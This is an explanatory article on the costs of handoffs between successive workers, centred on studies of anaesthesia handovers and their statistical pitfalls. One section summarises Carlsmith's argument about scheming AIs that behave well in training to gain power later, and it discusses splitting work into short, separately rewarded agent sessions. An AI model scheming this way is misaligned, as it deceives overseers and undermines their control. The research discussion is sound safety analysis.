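# Shift-change handoffs in medicine, aviation and software: what they show about splitting long work among successive workers and AI agents

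## What is lost and what is gained when unfinished work changes hands?

A handoff is the passing of unfinished work, and responsibility for it, from one worker to the next. Hospital doctors hand off their patients when a shift ends. Aircraft mechanics hand off half-finished repairs, air traffic controllers hand off the aircraft in their sector, and some software companies pass a program between offices in different time zones at the end of each day. British writers, and many medical writers elsewhere, prefer the word "handover". Nurses also say "report" or "change-over", and on-call doctors say "sign-out". *Know Your Client and Know Your Team*, an article on moving patients safely between carers, describes all of these as transfers of rights, duties and obligations from one person or group to another.

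Most of the formal definitions come from medicine. The Joint Commission (2017), which accredits hospitals in the United States, defines a handoff as "a transfer and acceptance of patient care responsibility achieved through effective communication". People outside hospitals tend to leave out acceptance. A mechanic who leaves a note on the bench and goes home has passed on information, but nobody is responsible for the repair until someone reads the note and takes over.

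The definition in *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices* covers both temporary and permanent transfers. An anaesthetist who leaves a patient with a colleague during a break comes back still knowing what she had learned before she left. In a permanent transfer, the outgoing worker does not return, and the incoming worker can learn only from the briefing, the records and the work itself.

People who work on one job at the same time face a different problem. Four programmers writing four parts of a system must keep the parts compatible, but they can ask each other questions all day, and they finish the job earlier. Successive workers hold the job one at a time, and the person who could answer questions is leaving or asleep. Unless the work runs round the clock, passing it from one worker to the next does not finish it sooner. Real teams mix both arrangements. For example, a surgeon and an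 anaesthetist work simultaneously, and either may hand over to a successor halfway through the operation.

Decomposition cost is everything a long job loses when it is split into parts instead of being done by one worker in a single stretch. Continuity cost is the share of that loss that comes from changing workers: briefing time, lost information, and repeated or missed work. A mechanic who returns to his own half-dismantled gearbox after a night's sleep spends a few minutes finding his place, which is a decomposition cost but not a continuity cost. If a colleague takes over instead and spends an hour working out which bolts are loose, most of that hour is continuity cost.

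### How a handoff does harm, and how it helps

The most obvious harm is omission, as when the outgoing worker forgets to mention an allergy or a loosened bolt and the incoming worker has no reason to ask. *When teamwork is not enough*, a hospital study, points out that handoffs often take place under time pressure and amid interruptions. *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit* names distraction as one cause of omissions.

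Facts can also change meaning in a handover. A tired doctor may say "stable" to mean "no worse than this morning", and her successor may take it to mean "no need to look in before midnight". For this reason, *It sounds like a good handover but can I trust it* describes a handover as a two-way conversation in which both people have to reach agreement on how the patient is, rather than a simple transfer of information.

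A handoff list can contain every fact and still omit the reasons for decisions. The Joint Commission's *Inadequate hand-off communication* (2017) describes a wounded soldier who reached a rehabilitation unit confused and alone, with a pain-relief pump and a urinary catheter that the admitting nurse could not explain. Without the reason for a decision, an incoming worker cannot judge when to reverse it. For example, a programmer who deletes an odd-looking line of code may bring back the bug it was there to prevent.

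A handoff can also leave a task with no one responsible for it. A doctor orders a blood test at six, the shift changes at seven, the result arrives at eight, and each doctor assumes that the other will read it. In other cases, both doctors order the same test. *Know Your Client and Know Your Team* lists delayed and duplicated tests among the consequences of poor handovers, along with misused medicines and unexpected readmissions.

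Even a flawless handoff takes time. The Joint Commission's alert repeats an estimate that a typical teaching hospital may have more than 4,000 handoffs a day. If each took five minutes, to pick a number for illustration, that would be over 330 hours of conversation a day and twice as many working hours, since each handoff occupies two people. Many hospitals try to use the time well by adopting a structured protocol, which sets out what people must say, write and confirm at a handoff, and in what order. I-PASS, a common one, covers the severity of the illness, a patient summary, an action list and plans for what might go wrong, and ends with the incoming clinician summarizing what they have heard.

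But handoffs also let workers rest. Limits on working hours are one reason hospitals have so many shift changes. In American residency programmes, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school, these limits shortened the time that one doctor stays with a patient and increased the number of handoffs.

The other benefit is fresh-eyes detection, in which an incoming worker finds an error that the outgoing worker missed. Somebody who has spent nine hours believing that a patient has pneumonia reads each new result in that light. A newcomer has to piece the evidence together again and may find that it doesn't fit the diagnosis. *Am I getting an accurate picture*, an article on handover in remote settings, draws on an earlier review to list the purposes of a handover, including "resilience", the capacity of the conversation to expose errors in its own assumptions.

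### A simple account of the cost

These losses and gains fit into a short sum, with everything in hours of work:

net cost per handoff = briefing time + (chance of losing something × its cost) − (chance of catching an error × its saving)

Multiply this by the number of handoffs, then subtract whatever the job saves because nobody works tired.

In this example, five people do a 40-hour job in successive eight-hour stints, with four handoffs. The other numbers are invented too. Each briefing takes half an hour, counting both people's time. Each handoff has a 5% chance of losing something that takes 10 hours to put right (0.5 hours on average) and a 4% chance of catching an error that would have added 10 hours of work (0.4 hours on average). Each handoff therefore adds an average of 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6 hours, and all four add 2.4 hours, or 6% of the job. The table changes one number at a time.

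| Invented case | Briefing | Average loss | Average saving | Net per handoff | Handoffs | Whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five stints, as above | 0.5 h | 0.5 h | 0.4 h | 0.6 h | 4 | 2.4 h (6%) |
| Loss twice as likely (10%) | 0.5 h | 1.0 h | 0.4 h | 1.1 h | 4 | 4.4 h (11%) |
| Catching an error more likely (10%) | 0.5 h | 0.5 h | 1.0 h | 0 h | 4 | 0 h |
| Forty stints of one hour | 0.5 h | 0.5 h | 0.4 h | 0.6 h | 39 | 23.4 h (58.5%) |

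The calculation is crude. In the row with forty stints, the briefing still takes half an hour. That may be too pessimistic, since an hour's work leaves little to report, or it may be about right, since the newcomer has to understand the whole job and not just the last hour. The calculation also treats the handoffs as independent, although an error missed at one handoff can grow through later ones.

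The average also doesn't show how unevenly the losses fall. With a 5% chance of a loss at each of four handoffs, about 81% of such jobs lose nothing and the other 19% lose ten hours or more. A manager who sees three or four jobs go smoothly has therefore learned very little about the risk.

Handoffs reduce fatigue only when the work cannot wait. If it can wait, one person can do it over five days and sleep in between. A patient on the operating table or an aircraft in the air cannot wait, so the choice is between a handoff and a worker who grows more tired by the hour. In the first invented case, handoffs save time overall if a single worker would have lost more than 2.4 hours to fatigue.

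### How researchers state the harm

*Handoffs, safety culture, and practices* cites a 2006 Joint Commission evaluation that attributed at least 35% of sentinel events (the accreditor's term for grave harm to patients) to handoff errors, and later estimates that implicate such errors in nearly 80% of serious events between 2004 and 2014. Neither figure can supply the chance of a loss in the sum above, because investigators started from the serious events and looked back for causes. To calculate a rate per handoff, we would also need to count the handoffs after which nothing went wrong, and there are thousands of those a day.

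Researchers therefore compare cases with and without a handoff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,200 operations pass from one anaesthetist to another and 1,200 do not. In the handoff group, 300 patients (25%) have a complication, compared with 240 (20%) in the other group. The risk difference is five percentage points, or one extra complication for every twenty operations with a handoff.

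The odds ratio is less intuitive. Odds are the number of patients who have the event divided by the number who do not, here 300/900 (0.33) and 240/960 (0.25), which gives an odds ratio of about 1.33. The risk rose by only a quarter, so it is a mistake to read this as a third more complications. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, warn that this misreading exaggerates an effect, especially when the event happens to more than about 20% of people, and they call it quite common in published reports. The two ratios are nearly equal for rare events. Risks of 2.5% and 2% give an odds ratio of 1.26 and a risk ratio of 1.25, although the risk difference is now only half a percentage point.

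Two groups of patients will differ a little by luck alone. A confidence interval is the range "within which the true value could plausibly lie", according to the University of Nottingham's *Confidence interval*, given the observed difference. For the invented operations, the usual 95% interval for the risk difference is 1.7 to 8.3 percentage points. With 120 patients in each group and the same percentages, it would be about −5.5 to 15.5. That range includes zero, so nobody could tell from such a study whether handoffs harm patients, help them or do neither.

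A narrow interval does not rule out confounding, in which a third factor makes both the handoff and the bad outcome more likely. In surgery, the obvious candidate is the length of the operation. Suppose 30% of long operations and 15% of short ones have complications, whoever gives the anaesthetic. Suppose also that 800 of the 1,200 operations with a handoff are long, against 400 of the 1,200 without, because long operations are more likely to run past the end of a shift. The handoff group then has 240 + 60 = 300 complications and the other group has 120 + 120 = 240. These totals match the ones above, even though the handoffs in this example did no harm.

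An adjusted estimate is an estimate of an effect after statistical correction for measured confounding factors. In the invented case, simply comparing long operations with long ones and short with short makes the difference disappear. Real studies correct for many factors at once. Higgins and colleagues generally prefer adjusted estimates when treatment was not randomly assigned, because they usually reduce confounding, though they may not remove it. Catalog of Bias' *Confounding* gives the example of the heart drug digoxin. Patients who took it died more often, even after adjustment for plausible confounders, yet a randomised trial found no excess of deaths. The patients on the drug had probably been sicker to begin with. Similarly, a surgical record may give the length of an operation but omit how worried the team was.

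Deaths are rare in most operations, so researchers often use a composite outcome, which counts a case if any of several bad events happened. Counting more events makes a real effect easier to detect. However, *Composite end points and competing risks analysis* explains that a composite normally gives a death and a return to hospital the same weight. A composite can also hide differences between its components. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* describes a trial of two blood-thinning drugs in which patients on one had fewer heart attacks and patients on the other had fewer major bleeds, but the composite showed no significant difference. Composite outcomes for handoffs call for the same caution, and it helps to know who chose the components and when. In *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) want trial investigators to fix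 such definitions in advance, since a different definition can produce a different result.

### Why AI safety researchers ask

AI safety researchers have a separate reason to accept the losses from handoffs. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks when training might give a model goals that reach beyond the training episode, roughly the stretch of time over which training actively pushes the model to care about consequences. Such goals worry him because a model that holds them might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He argues that even a month-long episode puts no direct pressure on a model to care about anything after the month, but he still thinks long episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, since they accustom a model to reasoning about distant consequences. He admits that part of this is a very hazy intuition. For some long tasks, he suggests instead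 using a model that cares only about the immediate reward for the next step it proposes, under supervisors who can recognise a good step even if they could not have thought of it. Over a year, such a system might be less like one agent than like "a succession of distinct agents". A chain of short agent sessions, each leaving a handoff note for the next, would be similar. A session is one continuous run of an AI agent, which ends when somebody stops it or when its context window (the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at once) is full. The chain would avoid the danger only if training also rewarded each session separately, because rewarding the final result of the whole chain would amount to a long episode again. Carlsmith grants that methods of this kind may not compete with simply training a model on long-horizon goals. How far behind they would fall depends partly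 on how much is lost at each handoff, which research on human shifts may help to estimate.

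## Does changing the anaesthetist during an operation harm the patient?

An anaesthetist keeps a patient unconscious, free of pain and alive while a surgeon works. If she leaves halfway through, her replacement needs to know what else is wrong with the patient, which drugs she has given and when the next doses are due, how much blood the patient has lost, whether the breathing tube was hard to place, and what the surgeon is about to do. She has to explain all this while still looking after the patient. Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes*, a review of the research, say a good checklist has eight headings and more than 24 items, and infer that a spoken handover alone probably leaves a lot out. She may also know things that would not fit on a list, such as having learned over three hours that this patient's blood pressure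 drops sharply after even a small dose. Sun, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults*, note that the replacement has little time to gain "an intuitive grasp of the patient's physiology".

Sun and colleagues cite an online survey of 216 American anaesthesia clinicians, 93% of whom knew of complications or mismanagement after a poor handover. Most of them said this happened "rarely".

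The change of anaesthetist during an operation is probably the best-studied handoff, mainly because such changes are easy to count. The rest of the surgical team usually stays for the whole operation, so the anaesthetist may be the only person who changes. Anaesthetic records and bills show that a change took place, and hospital records show who died, was readmitted or had complications. Doctors on a ward hand over the same patient many times in a week, which makes it much harder to tie a bad outcome to any one change. *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care*, a study from the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, adds that anaesthetists often have to decide quickly, from what they already know, without going back to the records. If losing information in a handoff harms patients, the harm should therefore be especially likely here.

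### The Ontario study

The largest study came from Ontario, Canada, in 2018. Ontario's government pays for the hospital care of its roughly 14 million residents, and an anaesthetist who permanently takes over a colleague's case can claim payment only with a special billing code. The researchers used that code to find complete handovers, in which the first anaesthetist did not return. They studied adults who had major surgery between April 2009 and March 2015, including only operations that normally take at least two hours and need at least one night in hospital. They excluded one hospital because it used the code for care in the recovery room. That left 313,066 patients, of whom 5,941 (1.9%) had a complete handover.

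The main outcome was death, readmission to hospital or a major complication within 30 days. This occurred in 44% of patients with a handover and 29% of those without, a gap of 14.1 percentage points. But the two groups had very different operations. The median operation took 275 minutes with a handover and 180 without. About 42% of the handover cases were urgent, against 27.5% of the others, and 17% were brain or related surgery, against 6.5%.

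To correct for this, the researchers estimated each patient's chance of having a handover from age, sex, existing illnesses, the kind, length and urgency of the operation, the hospital, and the first anaesthetist's years since graduation. They then weighted each patient by the inverse of the chance of being in the group they were in, handover or no handover. In the previous section's invented example, 800 of 1,200 long operations had a handover, as did 400 of 1,200 short ones. A long operation had a two-in-three chance of a handover, so each long operation that had one counts 1.5 times. A short operation had a one-in-three chance, so each short operation that had one counts three times. The handover group now represents 1,200 long and 1,200 short operations, with 540 complications, or 22.5%. Weighting the other group the same way also gives 22.5%, so the false difference disappears.

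In Ontario, weighting halved the difference. The composite outcome occurred in 35.9% of patients with a handover and 29.1% without, a gap of 6.8 points (95% interval 4.5 to 9.1). If the handovers caused this difference, they harmed one extra patient in every 15. Deaths were 1.2 points higher with a handover (3.9% against 2.7%, interval 0.5 to 2.0), and major complications were 5.8 points higher (3.6 to 7.9). Readmissions were also 1.2 points higher, but the interval ran from −0.3 to 2.7. Patients with a handover spent about a day longer in hospital. Several other statistical methods gave similar results.

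The result is still open to doubt because so few patients had a handover that their weights were large. A patient who had a handover when the records gave only a 2% chance of one counts 50 times, and one with a 0.5% chance counts 200 times. The most heavily weighted patients are therefore those whose records showed no reason for a handover. The anaesthetist may have fallen ill, or a case that was going badly may have passed to a more senior colleague, in which case the trouble would have caused the handover. The researchers could not check whether replacements were more senior because the records gave only the first anaesthetist's experience.

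The pattern of complications also fits the idea that some operations were harder in ways the records didn't show. After weighting, patients with a handover were 2.4 times as likely to need an unplanned return to the operating theatre, 2.1 times as likely to bleed badly and 1.9 times as likely to have a surgical wound come apart. An anaesthetist can influence bleeding, but a wound that comes apart is at least as strong a sign of a difficult operation or a frail patient as of a poor handover. Heart attacks and strokes did not rise by more than chance could explain. These comparisons were exploratory and covered many complications at once, so they don't settle the question.

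The researchers recommended keeping unnecessary handovers to a minimum until somebody showed that they were safe, but accepted that an anaesthetist's exhaustion might justify one. *Handover of anesthesia care associated with adverse patient outcomes*, an announcement from Lawson Research, a Canadian institute involved in the work, quotes one researcher as saying that "our assumptions of 'care neutrality' may be wrong". He linked the rise in handovers, which reached 2.9% of these operations in 2015, partly to on-call schedules with shorter hours.

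### Other hospitals, smaller effects

Results from other studies range from a near doubling of deaths to no effect. The table below lists the studies by first author, as Zou and colleagues do, so the Cleveland study appears as Saager. Terekhov is *Intraoperative Care Transitions Are Not Associated with Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (2016), and Saha appears to be Saha and Segal's *A Quality Improvement Initiative to Reduce Adverse Effects of Transitions* (2023). All the estimates are odds ratios except Sun's, which is a hazard ratio (a ratio of death rates over time).

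| First author | Patients | With a handover | Outcome | Adjusted estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saager | 135,810, non-cardiac, US | 39% | Death or major complication in hospital | 1.08 (1.05–1.10) per extra handover |
| Terekhov | 140,754, inpatients, US | 7.9% | Death or major complication in hospital | 0.96 (0.90–1.02) |
| Hyder | 927, bowel surgery, US | 43% | Death or major complication in 30 days | 1.44 (1.09–1.91) per extra senior anaesthetist |
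| Kannampallil | 78,321, children, US | 6.9% | Death or major complication in 30 days | 0.92 (0.75–1.13) |
| Hannan | 103,102, heart surgery, US | 8.5% | Death in hospital or within 30 days | 1.16 (1.01–1.32) |
| Sun | 102,156, heart surgery, Ontario | 1.9% | Death within 30 days | 1.89 (1.41–2.54) |
| Saha | 121,077, non-cardiac, US | 40% | Death or complication in 30 days | 1.09 (1.05–1.12) |
| Bloom | 5,937, heart surgery, US | 22% | Death in hospital or within 30 days of discharge | 1.15 (0.79–1.67) for one handover; 0.83 (0.36–1.90) for more |
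| Zhang | 6,962, chest surgery, China | 33% | Serious heart trouble within 7 days | 1.24 (1.03–1.50) |

Two of these figures differ from those Zou and colleagues report. They give Terekhov's odds ratio as 0.975, but its interval fits 0.957. For Sun they give 1.50, which comes from a secondary analysis.

The studies in the table measure handovers differently. Saager and Hyder estimate the effect of each additional change, and a patient in Cleveland could have four or more. Saha counted any change of anaesthetist, however short, while Saager ignored breaks of under 40 minutes among residents and nurse anaesthetists. That partly explains why the share of patients with a handover runs from under 2% to over 40%. Something unusual probably prompted many of the handovers in hospitals where they are that rare, whereas handovers in two operations out of five are routine. The two largest studies where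 handovers were routine, Saager and Saha, both found an increase in the odds of under 10%. Unusual cases may therefore have inflated the estimates from Ontario, although Hyder and Zhang found larger effects in smaller hospital groups where handovers were also common.

Saager's results depend heavily on adjustment for differences between patients and operations. The share of patients who died or had a major complication rose with the number of handovers, from 8.8% with none to 11.6% with one, 14.2% with two, 17.0% with three and 21.2% with four or more. Patients with any handover had a risk of about 13.7%, or 1.55 times the risk of those with none. After adjustment for the length, start time and type of operation, and for the patient's age, health and diagnosis, the odds rose by 8% per handover. That means 0.4 to 0.8 extra patients harmed per hundred handovers, compared with nearly seven in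 Ontario.

The Cleveland researchers also matched patients who had handovers with similar patients who had none. They found significantly worse outcomes after two, three, or four or more handovers, but did not report the same for a single one. They found no effect in operations lasting less than an hour, and none on the length of the hospital stay after adjustment. Experience made no visible difference, as the odds ratio was 1.07 both for changes of senior anaesthetist and for changes among residents and nurse anaesthetists. The clinic had no script for these handovers and did not normally use checklists.

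Sun and colleagues used the same Ontario billing code to study heart surgery between 2008 and 2019. The uncorrected death rates at 30 days were 6.9% with a handover and 2.2% without. Weighting reduced the first figure to 4.2%, which is still almost double the risk without a handover. When they instead corrected for the same kinds of factors by ordinary regression, the hazard ratio fell to 1.50. Both methods are respectable, and the gap between their results is a fair measure of how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices. A smaller study of heart surgery at a single Ontario hospital, which Sun and colleagues cite, found an odds ratio for death of 1.43 (interval 1.01 to 2.01).

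Many of Sun's patients probably also appear in the 2018 study, which included more than 50,000 Ontario heart operations in years that Sun's cohort also covers, so the two studies are not entirely separate evidence. O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, found no clear effect at two American hospitals and suggest that differences in how researchers treat confounding help explain why the studies disagree.

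### The randomised trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides who has a handover, so long and difficult operations should be spread evenly between the groups. The only such trial so far is HandiCAP, which ran in 12 German centres between June 2019 and June 2021 and is reported in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022). The investigators expected to find harm, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Impact of Handover of Anesthesia Care on Adverse Postoperative Outcomes*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. They measured a composite of death, readmission or a serious complication within 30 days, which is very close to the Ontario study's outcome.

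The trial enrolled 1,817 severely ill adults who were about to have major surgery of at least two hours. Nearly all were in class 3 of the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale, which means a serious disease that does not constantly threaten life. The investigators assigned 908 to a complete handover and 909 to none. The median duration of anaesthesia was 267 minutes, and in the handover group the first change came at a median of 144 minutes.

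The composite outcome occurred in 268 of 891 patients with a handover (30%) and 284 of 881 without (reported as 33%, though the counts give 32%). The reported difference was −2.5 percentage points, in favour of handover, with an interval from −6.8 to 1.9. None of the 19 secondary outcomes differed significantly. The next table compares the main results with the adjusted ones from Ontario, in percentage points. A plus sign means more harm with a handover.

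| Outcome within 30 days | Ontario, adjusted | HandiCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | +6.8 (+4.5 to +9.1) | −2.5 (−6.8 to +1.9) |
| Death | +1.2 (+0.5 to +2.0) | −1.3 (−2.8 to +0.2) |
| Readmission | +1.2 (−0.3 to +2.7) | −2.7 (−5.9 to +0.6) |
| Major complication | +5.8 (+3.6 to +7.9) | +0.3 (−3.6 to +4.1) |

The Ontario and HandiCAP intervals do not overlap for the composite or for deaths. Ontario's estimated increase of 6.8 points in the composite is far outside HandiCAP's interval, and so is 4.5, the bottom of Ontario's range. The intervals for complications overlap slightly, and those for readmission overlap a good deal. HandiCAP recorded only 19 and 30 deaths in its two groups, so the apparent benefit there could easily be due to chance.

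The HandiCAP trial is good evidence against the Ontario figure, but it cannot exclude an effect as small as Cleveland's. If 32.2% of patients come to harm without a handover, Cleveland's odds ratio of 1.08 would raise that to about 33.9%, an increase of 1.7 percentage points. HandiCAP's confidence interval extends to an increase of 1.9 points, or an odds ratio of 1.10.

The Ontario estimate could still be right for Ontario if German handovers are different. In a talk summarized by Rethinking Clinical Trials, Melanie Meersch-Dini of University Hospital Münster, whose team ran the trial, explained that German operating theatres have two levels of anaesthetist, one in the room and a senior one who supervises three or four rooms. In Canada one doctor usually looks after one patient directly. If the German supervisor stayed on while the doctor in the room changed, somebody who knew the case was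 still available. This is a reasonable explanation, but the Cleveland Clinic also uses supervisors, and there a change of junior staff appeared to do as much harm as a change of supervisor.

The handovers in the study may also have gone better than usual. The investigators told the staff what information to pass on, though not how. But none of the hospitals used a standard protocol, and Meersch-Dini said that the investigators left the staff to their daily routine. She also told a congress of ESAIC, the European society for anaesthesiology and intensive care, that the anaesthetist in the room did not know whether the patient was in the study, but the supervisor had to know to carry out the allocation. A supervisor who knows that a handover is coming can pick a quiet moment for it, which isn't possible when an anaesthetist suddenly falls ill.

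HandiCAP also left out night and weekend surgery. Meersch-Dini called this an open question, since fatigue and stress may matter more then. The observational evidence is contradictory. The Cleveland researchers found an association between handovers and harm in operations that began outside normal hours. Sun and colleagues found higher mortality after handovers only in heart operations that began during the normal working day, the hours HandiCAP covered. They also found the association with death after one year only in complex operations. The lack of emergencies is a more serious gap, because a trial of scheduled surgery on patients who have given consent provides little evidence about emergency surgery.

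For planned daytime surgery under this kind of supervision, the trial deserves more weight than all the cohorts together, although they are much larger.

### Why the pooled figures are too high

Zou and colleagues reached a much gloomier answer by combining the studies in a meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of the results of separate studies. From eight studies of a composite outcome, they calculated what they call an adjusted risk ratio of 1.44 (1.23 to 1.69) and concluded that a handover raises the risk by 44%. For deaths alone, they found a ratio of 1.49 (1.15 to 1.91).

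The 1.44 cannot be right if it is an average of adjusted results. The adjusted estimates for the eight studies are:

- Hyder: 1.44
- the 2018 Ontario study: 1.23
- Saha: 1.09
- Saager: 1.08
- O'Reilly-Shah: 1.05
- Terekhov: 0.96
- Kannampallil: 0.92
- HandiCAP: 0.89

A weighted average lies between the lowest and highest values that go into it, so this one could reach 1.44 only by giving all its weight to Hyder, the smallest of the eight studies, with 927 patients. The unweighted geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, is about 1.07. This is rough, because the list mixes odds ratios with a risk ratio and single handovers with extra ones. Hyder's study also has larger estimates, up to 2.04, for other ways of counting the staff, but using 2.04 instead raises the average only to about 1.12.

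Uncorrected figures would produce about 1.44. The uncorrected risk ratio is 1.48 in the Ontario study and about 1.55 in the Cleveland study. The most likely explanation is that the calculation used uncorrected patient counts labelled as adjusted results. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Zou and colleagues do not report doing so. They checked whether any single study was responsible by leaving out each in turn, and the association remained, but this check would not detect an error that affected most of the studies.

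The review's average for deaths also includes both the 2018 Ontario study and Sun's, and so probably counts some heart patients twice. The reviewers gave all 13 cohorts the same quality score, eight stars out of nine. They gave Sun's that score even though their own table lists the factors it adjusted for as "Not mentioned", when Sun and colleagues adjusted for dozens. By the reviewers' own measure, nearly 98% of the variation between the composite results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Even a correctly calculated average of such different results does not describe any particular hospital.

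An earlier review, from 2020, has the same weakness. It pooled four cohorts (Saager, Terekhov, Hyder and the Ontario study) and found a risk ratio of 1.40 (1.19 to 1.65). Where a study had reported the number of handovers, the reviewers compared all patients who had at least one with all who had none, which removed the study's adjustment for longer and harder operations. The four studies' adjusted estimates average about 1.16. Sun and colleagues cite 1.40 as the risk ratio for death, but it covers deaths and complications together.

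The adjusted estimates average roughly a 7% increase in the odds, which is close to the Cleveland result and just inside HandiCAP's interval. The increase may be real, or it may be confounding that the adjustments didn't remove. It would take another trial to find out which, and Zou and colleagues, who searched up to 15 June 2025, found none besides HandiCAP. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.08, in patients with the same risk as those in HandiCAP, would need about 12,000 people in each group.

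## Why is harm from handoffs hard to measure?

Until somebody runs a trial of that size, most evidence about handoffs will come from records of cases where handoffs were not assigned at random. When a patient in these records had a handoff and was harmed, the handoff may have caused the harm, resulted from it, or been a sign of a long and difficult case. A study's result can depend on how researchers deal with these possibilities.

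### What two extra hours of surgery can explain

O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues studied 12,111 operations between 2014 and 2017 at two Emory University hospitals in Atlanta. Each operation had a senior anaesthetist, who might be supervising several patients at once, and a trainee or non-physician anaesthetist who stayed in the room. The senior anaesthetist changed in 2,586 operations (21.3%), and both people changed in 1,320 (10.9%). The outcome was any of several complications, such as kidney failure, stroke, infection and blood clots, or a return to hospital within 30 days.

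This happened to 19.6% of patients whose senior anaesthetist changed and 13.3% of the others, an odds ratio of 1.58. However, the operations with a change lasted 246 minutes on average, against 131 for the rest, and their patients were somewhat sicker. The researchers therefore recalculated the odds ratio, correcting for factors they had listed before obtaining the data.

| Corrected for | Senior anaesthetist changed | Both anaesthetists changed |
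|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.58 (1.41–1.77) | 1.89 (1.64–2.17) |
| Age, sex and physical status | 1.51 (1.35–1.70) | 1.76 (1.53–2.03) |
| The same, plus length, complexity and evening or weekend start | 1.05 (0.92–1.19) | 1.12 (0.96–1.31) |

Correcting for age, sex and general health barely changed the result, and a researcher who stopped there would have reported that a handoff raised the odds of harm by half. The last step of the correction removed nearly all of that increase. Evening and weekend starts are unlikely to be the reason, since operations with a change of senior anaesthetist began at those times slightly less often than the others (3.2% against 4.4%). The length of the operations is a much more likely reason, since a longer operation is more likely to include a handoff and also gives the patient more time to lose blood or pick up an infection.

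The Emory paper's title, with its phrase "lack of association", slightly overstates the finding. The interval for a change of senior anaesthetist extends to 1.19, so the result is compatible with the small increase in the Cleveland study.

Correcting for an operation's length can also hide harm caused by the handoff. If an incoming anaesthetist needs longer to wake the patient because she doesn't know how he reacted to the drugs, the handoff has lengthened the operation, and any harm from the extra time is a result of the handoff. Comparing him with patients whose operations were just as long for other reasons hides that harm. Researchers could instead correct for the length that the surgeon expected on the morning of the operation, but this wouldn't account for operations that unexpectedly became difficult.

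### Trouble that comes before the handoff

A complication can cause a handoff. Imagine 1,000 operations that should all end at five o'clock, an hour before the anaesthetists go home. In 100 of them the patient bleeds heavily at half past four, the surgeon needs two more hours, and a new anaesthetist takes over at six. The other 900 end on time. The records will show a complication in every operation with a handoff and in none of the others, although every bleed began before the handoff.

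Researchers could leave out such cases if they had an anaesthetic record that gave the time of each event, but the billing code in the Ontario study showed only that a handover had happened, not when. Correcting for the length of the operation helps only partly, because it compares an operation that was planned for two hours but went wrong and took four with operations planned for four hours.

Anaesthetists can also create the opposite bias. Zou and colleagues write that anaesthetists are less inclined to hand over more complex or urgent operations, because they want to keep the patient safe. If one anaesthetist stays late with an unstable patient while another hands over an easy case, handoffs will look safer than they are. Zou and colleagues give no figures for how often this happens. Both habits may exist in the same hospital, and the balance between them could be one reason studies disagree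 even about the direction of the effect.

The time of day causes a similar problem. An operation that begins at 3 p.m. is much more likely to cross a 6 p.m. shift change than one that begins at 8 a.m. If afternoon operations also go worse because surgeons are tired, researchers may blame the handoff. The Emory correction would not account for this because it grouped together all weekday operations that started between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m.

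Workers may also behave differently because a shift is about to end. Chan, of Stanford University, found that emergency doctors near the end of a shift accept fewer patients, spend less time on those they do accept, and incur higher costs for them. A patient who arrives at that hour may therefore get worse care even before the handoff. A manager choosing shift lengths should count this as harm from the handoff, but it isn't evidence about whether a better briefing would help.

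### Long stays collect handoffs

On a hospital ward, a long stay is the equivalent of a long operation. Suppose a team of doctors changes once every 30 days, and that 1,000 mildly ill patients stay for three days each while 1,000 very ill patients stay for 15. About 100 of the mildly ill patients and 500 of the very ill ones will be in hospital when the team changes. If 1% of the mildly ill and 10% of the very ill die, whether or not their team changes, the death rate is 8.5% among patients who saw a change and 4.2% among those who did not, so the change appears to double the risk of death even though it has no effect.

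AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site, describes a study of more than 200,000 patients in Veterans Affairs hospitals. Patients whose stay spanned a change of resident team died more often, but the accompanying editorial cautioned that sicker patients with longer stays might have been more likely to die anyway.

Patients who stay in hospital longer have more chances of being there for a changeover, which can make changeovers appear to lengthen stays. *Analysis of Resident and Attending Physician End-of-Rotation Changeover Days* (Manzoor, Sundrelingam and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem in a study of 95,282 patients at four Toronto teaching hospitals, where residents normally changed over on the first Monday of the month. It grouped patients only by whether the first Monday after their admission was a changeover day, so someone who stayed six weeks was no more likely to be in the changeover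 group than someone who stayed one. Patients in that group stayed 0.20 days longer after the Monday than the others. Some earlier estimates were as high as 1.6 days, and Manzoor and colleagues think theirs may be lower because many earlier studies gave patients with long stays more chances to be counted in the changeover group.

### What counts as a handoff, and what counts as harm

Studies could disagree even with no confounding because they define handoffs differently. This is partly why their handoff rates range from 2% to 40%. At Emory alone, the rate nearly halves when the definition requires both anaesthetists to change instead of just the senior one. In one large study of heart surgery, a handoff counted only if different anaesthetists started and finished the operation. If a colleague covered for an hour in the middle, that would not count, but it would under a rule that counts every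 change.

Breaks may affect patients differently from permanent changes of anaesthetist. Zou and colleagues report that breaks in Terekhov's study were associated with slightly fewer deaths and complications (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.89 to 0.98). That could be a benefit of rest or another case of confounding, but either way, counting breaks and permanent changes together dilutes the result. If a permanent change harms four extra patients in every hundred, a break harms nobody, and half of the recorded handoffs are breaks, researchers will find two extra patients harmed per hundred. Most studies also report little or nothing about what the anaesthetists told each other, so they count a hurried word at the door and a careful ten-minute briefing as the same event.

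The outcomes that studies measure are often too crude to show the effects of lost information. The Emory composite includes urinary infections but not death, so a patient who died without a listed complication or a return to hospital would count as unharmed. A forgotten antibiotic may lead to an infection, but infections have many other causes. A forgotten painkiller may leave a patient in pain for an hour without affecting any of these measures.

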